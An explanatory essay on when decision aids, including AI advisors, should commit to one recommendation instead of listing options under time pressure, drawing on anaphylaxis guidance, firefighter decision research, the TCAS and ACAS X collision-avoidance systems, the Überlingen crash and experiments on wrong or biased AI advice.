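# When an AI advisor should commit to one recommendation instead of listing options

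## Recommendations, option lists and the cost of delay

Decision support is help with making a decision, whether from a colleague, a printed protocol, a cockpit alarm or an AI system such as a chatbot. Its designers must decide whether it should only describe the situation, list several possible actions, or recommend one. This choice matters most when delay does harm, because comparing options takes time, but a person in a hurry has little chance to notice that a single confident instruction is wrong.

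### One emergency, four kinds of advice

Suppose a woman with a nut allergy has just eaten dessert in a London restaurant. She has hives, her voice has gone hoarse and she feels faint. She has two adrenaline auto-injectors in her bag, pen-like devices that her doctor prescribed for this situation. Her friend asks an AI advisor what to do. The advisor judges that this is probably anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can threaten breathing and circulation. It can present that judgement in four formats.

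| Format | What the friend hears | What the friend still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Status information | These signs suggest anaphylaxis, which can be life-threatening. | Think of possible treatments, compare them, pick one, carry it out |
| Option list | You could use an injector, give an antihistamine tablet, call 999, or lay her down and watch. | Compare the four, pick one, carry it out |
| Single recommendation | Use one of her injectors now. | Carry it out, then work out what comes next |
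| Ordered plan | Use one of her injectors now and call 999. If she gets worse, or is no better after five minutes, use the second. | Carry it out, watch her and the clock |

Status information describes the situation or the risk without naming an action. An option list names two or more actions and leaves the choice to the person. A single recommendation names one action to take now. An ordered plan also starts with one action, but adds the next action and the sign that it is time to switch.

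The option list is a problem because every item on it is something a sensible person might do for an allergic reaction. According to Resuscitation Council UK's *Guidance* on anaphylaxis, an antihistamine alone usually settles an allergic rash, but the Council does not recommend antihistamines for airway, breathing or circulation problems. A friend who sees hives and knows the tablets from hay fever could easily pick the wrong item. Published advice for the public avoids this by giving an ordered plan. In Anaphylaxis UK's one-page flowchart, *What to do in an emergency* (2025), the helper lays the person flat, gives adrenaline without delay and calls 999, then gives a second dose if symptoms have not improved after five minutes or get worse.

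### Honest uncertainty and defensive equivocation

The advisor in the restaurant does not know that this is anaphylaxis and should not pretend to, but it can still be confident about what to do. Resuscitation Council UK tells healthcare providers, "If in doubt, give IM adrenaline" (IM means into the muscle). The Council also says that the five-minute interval before a second dose is pragmatic and has little science behind it. It still gives a single figure because a helper holding an adrenaline pen needs to know how long to wait.

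Defensive equivocation is hedging or listing that protects the advisor from blame but does not help the person decide. An advisor who replies that reactions vary, that several approaches exist and that only a professional can judge has said nothing false, but the friend still doesn't know what to do. One way to tell a useful hedge from a defensive one is to ask whether it could change what she does. "If the injector carries someone else's name, tell me" meets that test, while "Individual circumstances may differ" does not.

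An advisor is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about sixty of every hundred recommendations it makes with 60% confidence should prove right. Calibration does not determine how many actions to name, so an advisor that is 60% sure can still name one action and state the 60%. An advisor commits when it gives a single recommendation, or the first step of an ordered plan, with no more or less confidence than the evidence supports. It can also abstain, which means giving no recommendation.

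### Why time pressure changes the matter

With unlimited time, extra options do little harm, since the person can ignore the bad ones. Horvitz and Barry (2013, originally 1995) make a similar point from decision theory in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*. Information that takes no time or effort to process can only improve a decision, but people need both to read it. They cite George Miller's finding that people can consider at most five to nine items at once, and a 1965 experiment by Waugh and Norman that put the limit at two amid heavy distraction. A list of four treatments, each with a benefit and a risk, exceeds the second limit even before the person starts comparing them.

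Stress adds to the problem, but it impairs some tasks more than others. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which LeBlanc and colleagues put paramedics through a simulated cardiac emergency. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. Weighing up an unfamiliar list of options seems closer to the tasks that got worse than to following a rehearsed checklist.

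The best-known evidence on how experts decide under time pressure comes from firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. The researchers expected commanders who were short of time to compare only two options, but fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points showed any sign of a side-by-side comparison. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the action that typically went with it, usually in under a minute.

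The team built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. Its central claim, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first. The commander matches the scene to a familiar pattern, which suggests a usual action, some backups and what should happen next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action, then adopts it, adjusts it, or drops it for the next one.

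Testing one action at a time is fast, but it can miss the best action. In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a highway sign. The commander first considered the standard harness, but moving her into position for it would have endangered her and the crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, couldn't find a simple enough way to adapt it, and settled on a ladder belt, all in less than a minute. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Only afterwards did the commander think of tying a rope to her wrists, which would have been simpler and better.

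Expectations matter as much as actions in the model. A commander at a plastics factory fire expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were reaching the source. When no white smoke appeared, he inferred that the source was deeper in the building. His knowledge took the form of an ordered plan, with an action that came with a sign that it was not working.

The study has limits as support for single recommendations. Klein and colleagues relied on memories of past incidents, and they examined how commanders decided without scoring the quality of the decisions. They also hypothesised that people under time pressure would ignore decision aids that supply options, or do worse with them, and that aids which improve a person's grasp of the situation would help. For a veteran commander, the second hypothesis favours status information over a recommendation, because a commander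 who learns that the roof is about to fail will know what to do.

A novice has no such store of patterns. The same study includes a fire at an oil pumping station, unlike anything the local crews had seen. The commanders did deliberate over options for a long time, and one recalled that "our heads were like stone." The fire took seven days to contain, and they made real progress only after calling in consultants who had experience with fires of that size and saw at once what to do. The friend in the restaurant is like the local crews, and an advisor who gives her only status information assumes she has experience that she lacks.

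### The formats on the levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a standard vocabulary for this division of labour. It separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Decisions are rated on a ten-level scale, starting at level 1, where the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. From level 5 upwards the computer carries out the action, at level 5 only with the person's approval and at level 10 without regard to the person.

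Status information belongs to the analysis function, so it leaves the decision at level 1 however good it is. Option lists are at levels 2 and 3, and a single recommendation is at level 4. The ordered plan has no level of its own. It amounts to two level 4 suggestions, with the condition for the second fixed in advance. All four formats stay below level 5 because the friend holds the injector, not the advisor.

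Real systems can fit more than one level. Vista, which NASA's Mission Control Center put into service in 1993 to help engineers monitor the Space Shuttle's engines, displayed possible faults in order of probability and possible actions in order of expected value. That is an option list, but an engineer with ten seconds can treat its top line as a single recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. In the step from level 3 to level 4, for example, the person's job changes from choosing among options to checking a recommendation, which they may fail to do.

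### When is a list worth the wait?

An invented example shows how accuracy and delay trade off. Suppose an advisor's top action is right with probability 0.60, and the person can take it after 5 seconds. Given an option list instead, the person chooses rightly with probability 0.70 but takes 45 seconds. A right action loses 0.5% of its full value with each second of delay, and a wrong action is worth nothing. The expected values are:

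- Single recommendation: 0.60 × (1 − 0.005 × 5) = 0.585
- Option list: 0.70 × (1 − 0.005 × 45) ≈ 0.543

Committing to one recommendation is better here, even though the list leads to the right action more often. Delaying the advisor's top action from 5 to 45 seconds would reduce its expected value by 0.12, and the person's better choice would recover only about 0.08. If the person's accuracy stays the same, the list is better only if they can choose in less than about 33 seconds. If they take 45 seconds, they would have to be right more than 75% of the time. With unchanged accuracy, the list would still be better at 45 seconds if the loss from delay were below about 0.35% per second.

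An advisor should generally commit to one recommendation when doing so gives a higher p × v(t) than listing options would. Here p is the probability that the person ends up with the right action, t is the time until they take it, and v(t) is the share of the action's value that remains by then.

*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013; first published in 1997) gives the fuller theory, developed partly to help paramedics decide which trauma victims to transport first. Its "expected cost of delayed action" is the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action later. A second measure, the "expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis", uses the probabilities of what people will actually do after the delay instead of assuming they will choose the best action. The paper also distinguishes steady urgency, where value falls gradually, as in the example, from a deadline,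 where little value is lost before a certain moment and a great deal after it. This distinction can reverse the advice, because the list beats the single recommendation by 0.70 to 0.60 if nothing is lost until the sixtieth second, but is worthless if everything is lost at the thirtieth.

If the advisor's probabilities are sound, a person who knows only what the advisor knows cannot do better by choosing from the list than by taking the advisor's top action. The ten extra points that bring the list's accuracy to 0.70 must therefore come from something the person knows or can see and the advisor cannot. In the restaurant, this might be the name on the injector, since UK law does not let an untrained friend use a pen that a doctor prescribed for somebody else. The advisor can often get such a fact by asking. If one question raised the accuracy to 0.70 and delayed the action only until the 15-second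 mark, asking and then committing would be worth about 0.648, more than either format in the example.

Such measurements are rare. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), online participants solved logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. Under time pressure, participants who saw the AI's recommendation immediately scored 0.74 for accuracy and took 41 seconds per puzzle. Those who saw it only after giving their own answer scored 0.76 and took 55 seconds. The experiment compares two timings of one recommendation, not a recommendation with a list, but the same rule applies. The faster arrangement is better if a decision loses more than about 0.17% of its initial value per second. The difference in accuracy was not statistically reliable, so the true threshold could be lower.

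The calculation leaves out several things that could reverse its result. It treats a wrong action as useless but harmless. If wrong actions do harm, the case for the list is stronger, because the list leads to fewer wrong actions. In the invented example, the list becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds about 0.43 on the same scale, a little under half the value of a prompt right action. The calculation also treats the person's behaviour as fixed, but a single recommendation can lead to over-reliance, where the person follows wrong advice even though they could have done better without it. Finally, it assumes that one action is right for everybody, which is false when the right treatment depends on what the patient values.

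The last omission is the chance to revise, which favours the ordered plan. Suppose that in the same example a wrong first action can be seen to have failed after 35 seconds, and that the advisor's second action, which is right in a further 25% of cases, can start at 40 seconds. The second action adds 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, bringing the value of the whole plan to 0.785. Someone working from the list could also try again, but would not start their first action until 45 seconds. The ordered plan gains this advantage only if the wrong first action does no lasting harm and the person can recognise that it has failed.

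## Aircraft collision alarms that give pilots one order

Pilots of two aircraft on a collision course have limited time to avoid each other. Airliners carry an alarm for this situation, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It always gives the pilots a single recommendation, such as to climb, instead of a list of options.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, trace TCAS to a series of mid-air collisions in the United States. After one of them killed 82 people over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made the system compulsory. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry it. TCAS is meant to catch mistakes by controllers and pilots, so it assesses the danger independently, but it still depends on the pilots to carry out its order.

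### How TCAS arrives at one order

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and height. If an aircraft could become a threat, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and a cockpit display highlights that aircraft. This traffic advisory is status information that prepares the crew and helps them look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre based on it alone.

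To decide whether an order is necessary, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that moment. If both the time and the distance are small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent. In each simulation, the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. TCAS picks the direction that leaves more space between the aircraft, then the gentlest rate that still leaves enough. The crew hears an order such as "Climb, climb", and an instrument marks in green the vertical speeds to fly and in red those to avoid.

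This order is officially called a resolution advisory. TCAS chooses it by comparing options side by side, a step Klein's fire commanders mostly skipped, but it finishes before the pilots hear anything, so the comparison takes none of their time.

Two crews can each make a sensible choice and still collide, for example if both climb. So when both aircraft carry TCAS, a unit that issues an order also sends the other aircraft a message not to climb or not to descend. If the two units select incompatible orders at the same instant, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its order.

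TCAS reassesses the order every second. If the other aircraft moves so that the first manoeuvre would no longer work, TCAS can strengthen the order, for example by increasing a descent from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse it from a descent to a climb. It can also weaken an order once it has created enough space. Pilots may therefore follow several orders in sequence, but they receive each one only when it is due.

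### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. One was a Tupolev airliner from Moscow with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two. One controller in Zurich was handling both alone while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He also had to keep moving to a second workstation to deal with a late arrival at another airport. His first instruction came a minute too late to guarantee the normal separation. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

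| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Crew hears "Traffic, traffic" | Crew hears "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Level flight | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew complies | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilots begin to descend |
| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the crew complies | Descending |
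| 13 | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it | Descending |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Three seconds after TCAS ordered a climb, the Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on this flight, pointed out the order. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether they should descend, and the controller's second call cut the discussion short. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board them died.

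Either order alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed instead, the Boeing would have passed below it. The crew had two conflicting recommendations, which amounted to a list of two options. Choosing between them was particularly hard because the crew first had to decide which advisor to trust, and neither advisor had access to the other's recommendation.

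The Boeing's pilots promptly followed TCAS's order, but their safety still depended on the other crew, because the two TCAS units could coordinate their orders but not the pilots' responses. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that the Tupolev was descending and ordered the Boeing to climb. The version on board could reverse an order only under strict conditions, one of which was that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so neither crew received a reversal. The designers had set these conditions because frequent reversals would have undermined pilots' trust in the system. They later modified TCAS to handle this kind of encounter.

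The Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing's lights, but the BFU concluded that nobody could reliably judge another aircraft's height or flight path by eye on a dark night with no visual references. In its view, a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The crew therefore lacked the extra knowledge that would have made it worthwhile to choose for themselves.

### Which advisor comes first?

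The Tupolev's operations manual supported obeying either the controller or TCAS. One passage described controllers' instructions and a good lookout as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order, while a table listed the response to a climb order under recommendations to the crew. The manual told crews to put the warning of approaching ground above TCAS, but it had no rule for a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

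International guidance was little better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. It had also published a clear warning against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS order, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had recommended in 1998 that pilots with conflicting instructions follow TCAS, but their leaflet had no legal force in this case because neither operator's country was a member. BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident.

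The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS orders in a simulator, under a programme based on clear American guidance. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and neither pilot at the controls had ever responded to a real order.

ICAO has since required pilots to follow a TCAS order even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Under guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots must also immediately tell the controller about any order that conflicts with the current instruction. Once the aircraft are clear of each other, pilots return to the height the controller last assigned.

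TCAS should take priority over the controller because it updates its picture every second, whereas the Zurich controller's radar image changed every 12 seconds. The Boeing's descent did not appear on his screen until eight seconds before the collision, and he was looking at another aircraft by then. TCAS also coordinates with the other aircraft's unit, so a pilot who overrides it may undo a manoeuvre that the other crew is relying on.

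A ranking fixed in advance also works when the advisors cannot talk to each other. In 2002, ICAO's rules already barred controllers from interfering with a TCAS manoeuvre once a pilot had reported it. But other radio traffic blocked the frequency, so the Boeing's crew could not report their manoeuvre until 23 seconds after the TCAS order. The Tupolev's crew could have applied a fixed ranking without waiting for any message.

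### How ACAS X gets one order from uncertain data

TCAS predicts one path for each aircraft and assumes a standard response from the pilot. Both assumptions can be wrong, and engineers have added many special rules to compensate. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a successor, ACAS X, that replaces most of these rules with a table of expected costs.

*Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014), a US Federal Aviation Administration presentation, describes how the system chooses an action. First, ACAS X estimates how likely each possible state of the two aircraft is, where a state includes their relative positions and speeds. Second, it looks up the expected cost of each available action in a table covering about 10 million states. Third, it selects the action with the lowest expected cost. In Castle's example, doing nothing costs 0.8, descending 0.9, climbing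 0.2 and levelling off 0.1. The pilot would hear an order to level off, but would not be told that climbing had nearly as low a cost.

The system repeats these steps every second with new measurements. Because the measurements are imprecise, ACAS X uses a probability distribution over where the aircraft might be instead of a single estimate. It can therefore select an action that is acceptable in all the plausible states over one that would be excellent in the most likely state. The uncertainty affects which order the pilot gets, but ACAS X states the order without qualification.

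Engineers calculate the table in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. They start by giving a high cost to states in which the aircraft collide and no cost to those in which they miss. They then move one time step back and calculate the cost of each action in each state:

cost of an action = immediate cost of the action + average cost of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities

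The lowest of these becomes the cost of the state, which is used in the calculation one step further back. Suppose that a collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. In some state one step before the possible collision, doing nothing leads to a collision 70% of the time, and a climb order reduces this to 20%. Doing nothing then costs 0.70, and ordering a climb costs 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. The best action is therefore to order the climb, and the cost of that state is 0.21.

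Repeating this for every state accounts for more possible sequences of events than there are particles in the universe, but in 2012 an ordinary desktop computer could do it in about 10 minutes. The system on board the aircraft only has to look up the answers.

### When does an alert pay?

Castle gives a set of illustrative rewards. A near mid-air collision scores −1, an alert −0.01, reversing an order −0.01 and strengthening one −0.009. There is also a tiny reward of 0.0001 for being clear of conflict, which makes little difference to the comparison. If p₀ is the risk of a near collision without an alert and p₁ is the risk with one, the alert pays when:

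p₀ − p₁ > 0.01

To be worthwhile, an alert must cut the risk by more than one percentage point. If it reduces the risk from 3% to 0.5%, the total penalty is 0.015 with an alert and 0.03 without one, so ACAS X should alert. If the risk is only 0.8% to begin with, no alert can reduce it enough. This threshold rises if the order might later have to be reversed. With a 50% chance of reversal, the alert must cut the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points.

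These numbers reflect a value judgement that one near collision is as bad as 100 alerts. A designer who cares more about nuisance alarms would choose a different ratio. Writing the ratio down lets others see it and argue with it. The same approach can set the penalties for errors and silence when scoring a language model.

The optimal policy issues no alert in some situations that look dangerous. Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example from a simplified version of ACAS X, in which a collision is less than five seconds away. The simplified model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so an order would come too late to help and would still count as an alert. In reality some pilots react faster, so the full model assigns probabilities to many different delays.

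The second case was more surprising, even to many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height and there is still time, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher, because an immediate order might be unnecessary, or might send the aircraft in the wrong direction and have to be reversed.

Another invented example shows why waiting can be better. Suppose an immediate alert leaves a 0.3% risk of a near collision and has a 40% chance of needing a reversal. On Castle's scale, its expected penalty is 0.01 for the alert, 0.004 for the possible reversal and 0.003 for the collision risk, or 0.017 in total. If ACAS X waits two seconds, there is a 50% chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need no alert. Otherwise it issues an order in a direction that is now clear, with a penalty of 0.01 for the alert and a 0.6% collision risk because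 less time remains. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.50 × 0.016 = 0.008, less than half as much. Waiting is better unless the risk after the late alert exceeds 2.4%.

This is a brief abstention, since the system reassesses the situation a second later. An advisor that won't have another chance to give advice has less reason to withhold it.

In simulations, ACAS X was safer than TCAS and gave fewer nuisance alarms. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that TCAS left about 9% of the near-collision risk that aircraft would face without any such system, and ACAS X left about 5%, a reduction of roughly 46%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, and 78% fewer where aircraft deliberately pass 1,000 feet apart vertically, which was the largest drop. Castle reports similar results for a later version, which alerted in 61% to 67% as many encounters as TCAS, depending on the source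 of its tracking data.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one category, approaches to parallel runways. It issued 38% more alerts there because the engineers had not included these approaches in the model they used to calculate the table. A policy that is optimal for its model can still give poor advice in situations the model leaves out.

Fewer alerts matter because most TCAS orders in the United States come during normal, safe flying. The simulations do not show how crews would respond to ACAS X over years of use, and the evidence from real flights on whether pilots obey comes from TCAS. The version of ACAS X for large airliners uses the same coordination messages as TCAS, so aircraft with either system can fly in the same airspace. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study of European traffic, assumed that every aircraft carried TCAS version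 7.1, as European rules required.

### How often do pilots follow the order?

Michalski and Drozdowski work for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency. They examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds, leaving out shorter ones because pilots might not have had time to respond.

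The pilots' responses were judged in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed that TCAS ordered. Method B compares the change in vertical speed by then with the change expected if the pilot takes five seconds to react and the aircraft then accelerates at a normal rate.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
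| Right direction but too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The columns cover different sets of orders, 1,032 for method A and 894 for method B, which includes fewer orders to level off. But the gap in opposite responses comes mainly from how the methods define an opposite response. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates downwards at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute at the eighth second. Method A can therefore count a correct response as a manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

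Michalski and Drozdowski themselves think method A may overcount opposite responses. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, published by the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), warned that 34% of crews had manoeuvred the wrong way. The possible overcount weakens that figure, because the associations were responding to the study's first edition, which used only method A. Their advice does not depend on the figure. According to FlightGlobal, IFALPA told crews always to follow the order and not to assume that an aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display.

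Even by Method B, only 30% of crews were following a climb order after eight seconds and 34% a descend order, compared with 62% to 69% for orders to level off. About 40% responded too weakly to the climb and descend orders, and almost a quarter did not respond at all. Among the climb and descend orders still active after 12 seconds, nearly four in five crews were responding the same way as at eight seconds.

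Crews seem more likely to follow an order that fits what they are already doing. When TCAS ordered a climb, 40% of the crews who were already climbing followed it properly, compared with 25% of those who were descending and two of the 22 who were flying level. None of the 16 level crews who were ordered to descend did so properly. These groups are small, but the pattern is a problem for any emergency advisor, because its advice matters most when the person would otherwise do something else.

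Crews also often failed to follow second orders. TCAS issued about 30 that strengthened or reversed the first one, and by method A, crews either did not follow or flew opposite to more than half of them. An ordered plan requires this kind of switch, though naming the second step in advance might make it easier.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. In close encounters with a single descend order, the vertical distance between the aircraft as they passed averaged 407 feet when crews followed the order, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they flew the opposite way. By method A, these averages come from four, twelve and two cases respectively. The radar data had a resolution of only about four seconds, and the vertical speeds were estimates.

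Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews fail to comply. Frequent unnecessary alerts are a plausible reason, since they may lead pilots to doubt later ones. Some crews may not receive orders at all. In a two-week sample of airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, a mode that reports nearby aircraft but gives no orders. Crews probably selected this mode by mistake in most cases, though some cases may have been technical faults.

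The main lesson for designers is that the chance of a good outcome depends on whether people follow the advice as well as on its accuracy. The invented example in the previous section assumed that everyone follows the single recommendation. If people who ignore it gain nothing, it does better than the option list only when more than about 93% of people follow it. The threshold would be lower if some people who didn't follow it at first found the right action anyway, or followed it late but in time.

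An advisor can also plan for people who don't follow its orders perfectly. The full ACAS X model includes both slow and fast pilot responses. If the engineers had assumed that every pilot reacted instantly, the best policy would allow alerts much closer to collision.

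## What happens when the single recommendation is wrong

Collision alarms are less useful when pilots don't follow good orders. If pilots always obeyed, that problem would go away, but bad orders would become more dangerous because pilots would no longer catch the advisor's mistakes. Several experiments have measured the effects of wrong advice, and two of them compared advice that names an action with advice that only describes the situation.

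### Pilots with status and command displays

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both kinds of advice on in-flight icing, which changes how an aircraft handles and can make it stall. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display with information about the icing, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding. The aid was accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

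Accurate advice of either kind helped pilots handle the ice better. With inaccurate advice, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. Their groups were small, and each pilot used only one kind of display, so differences between the pilots could explain part of the gap.

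A command is harder to check than a description because it contains less of the advisor's reasoning. The advisor has to diagnose the problem, predict what each action would do and decide which outcome is best, but the command contains only the conclusion. Suppose a cockpit aid wrongly diagnoses ice on the tail, which can require pulling the nose up, whereas a stalled wing requires pushing it down. The pilot can compare "ice on the tail" with what the aircraft is doing, but to check "nose up" they must first work out which problem it is meant to solve. Showing the diagnosis also leaves the pilot to choose the response, and they may notice the error while doing so.

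Whether commands are worth this risk depends on how often the aid is right and how much a right command adds. In an invented example, pilots handle 60% of icing encounters well without an aid. With one, their success rates are:

| Display | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 80% | 45% |
| Command | 90% | 20% |

If the aid is right with probability r, the command display is better when:

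0.90r + 0.20(1 − r) > 0.80r + 0.45(1 − r)

This holds when r is above about 0.71. An aid that is right only half the time would raise the success rate to 62.5% as a status display but lower it to 55% as a command display. Sarter and Schroeder's much stricter condition, perfect reliability, follows only if a right command helps no more than a right description. That seems unlikely when time is short, because a command saves the pilot a step.

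A recommendation can also come with a warning about its own reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls, judged the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is the kind of switch an ordered plan requires.

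### Should the caller get police or medical help?

Advice can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 516 non-experts and 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The experiment randomly varied whether he was white or African-American and whether the summary presented him as Muslim.

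A baseline group decided without advice. Four other groups saw suggestions from a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers created the biased version by training the model further on about 2,000 short example sentences, and it then suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The suggestions were either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

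The baseline group showed no detectable bias. Among clinicians who received prescriptive advice from the biased model, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience offered little protection. When the same biased model only flagged a risk of violence, neither the clinicians' nor the non-experts' decisions differed reliably by the men's race or religion.

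The descriptive wording did this partly by making people follow the model less, even when it was unbiased. The table shows how much a suggestion or flag from the model multiplied the odds that a participant would call the police, where 1 means no effect.

| Participants | Prescriptive, unbiased | Prescriptive, biased | Descriptive, unbiased | Descriptive, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
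| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police 40% of the time, multiplying the odds by 2.74 raises that to about 65%, and multiplying them by 1.57 raises it to about 51%. For non-experts, the effect of the unbiased model's flags was too small to distinguish from zero. They avoided the biased model's influence by largely ignoring both models' flags, while clinicians gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags and none to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

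The experiment cannot show how much harm this did, because the researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong, and unbiased advice is not always correct. The two formats also differed in content. When the prescriptive model did not suggest calling the police, it recommended medical help, whereas the descriptive model showed no flag. These explicit recommendations may explain some of the stronger influence of prescriptive advice.

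Participants also had no time limit, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished the survey in under five minutes, so the people who resisted the biased flags had time to think about them. A later experiment with doctors treating sepsis, however, supports giving a recommendation rather than withholding it.

### Relying on advice against the clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, set an actual time limit on individual decisions. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a 10-second countdown, and when time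 ran out the interface restricted what they could do. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made genuine, substantial errors on many of the others.

An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI's advice and got it wrong. In another 29, the AI's correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But it seemed to make the errors larger, with an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it.

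The experts also relied on the AI more when they were short of time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues had too few harmful changes to test their size statistically. They also had no second round without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may only reflect people's inconsistency when they judge the same image twice.

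Even so, the AI reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI could therefore help more under time pressure and still do more damage when it was wrong, although the difference between the two improvements was not statistically reliable.

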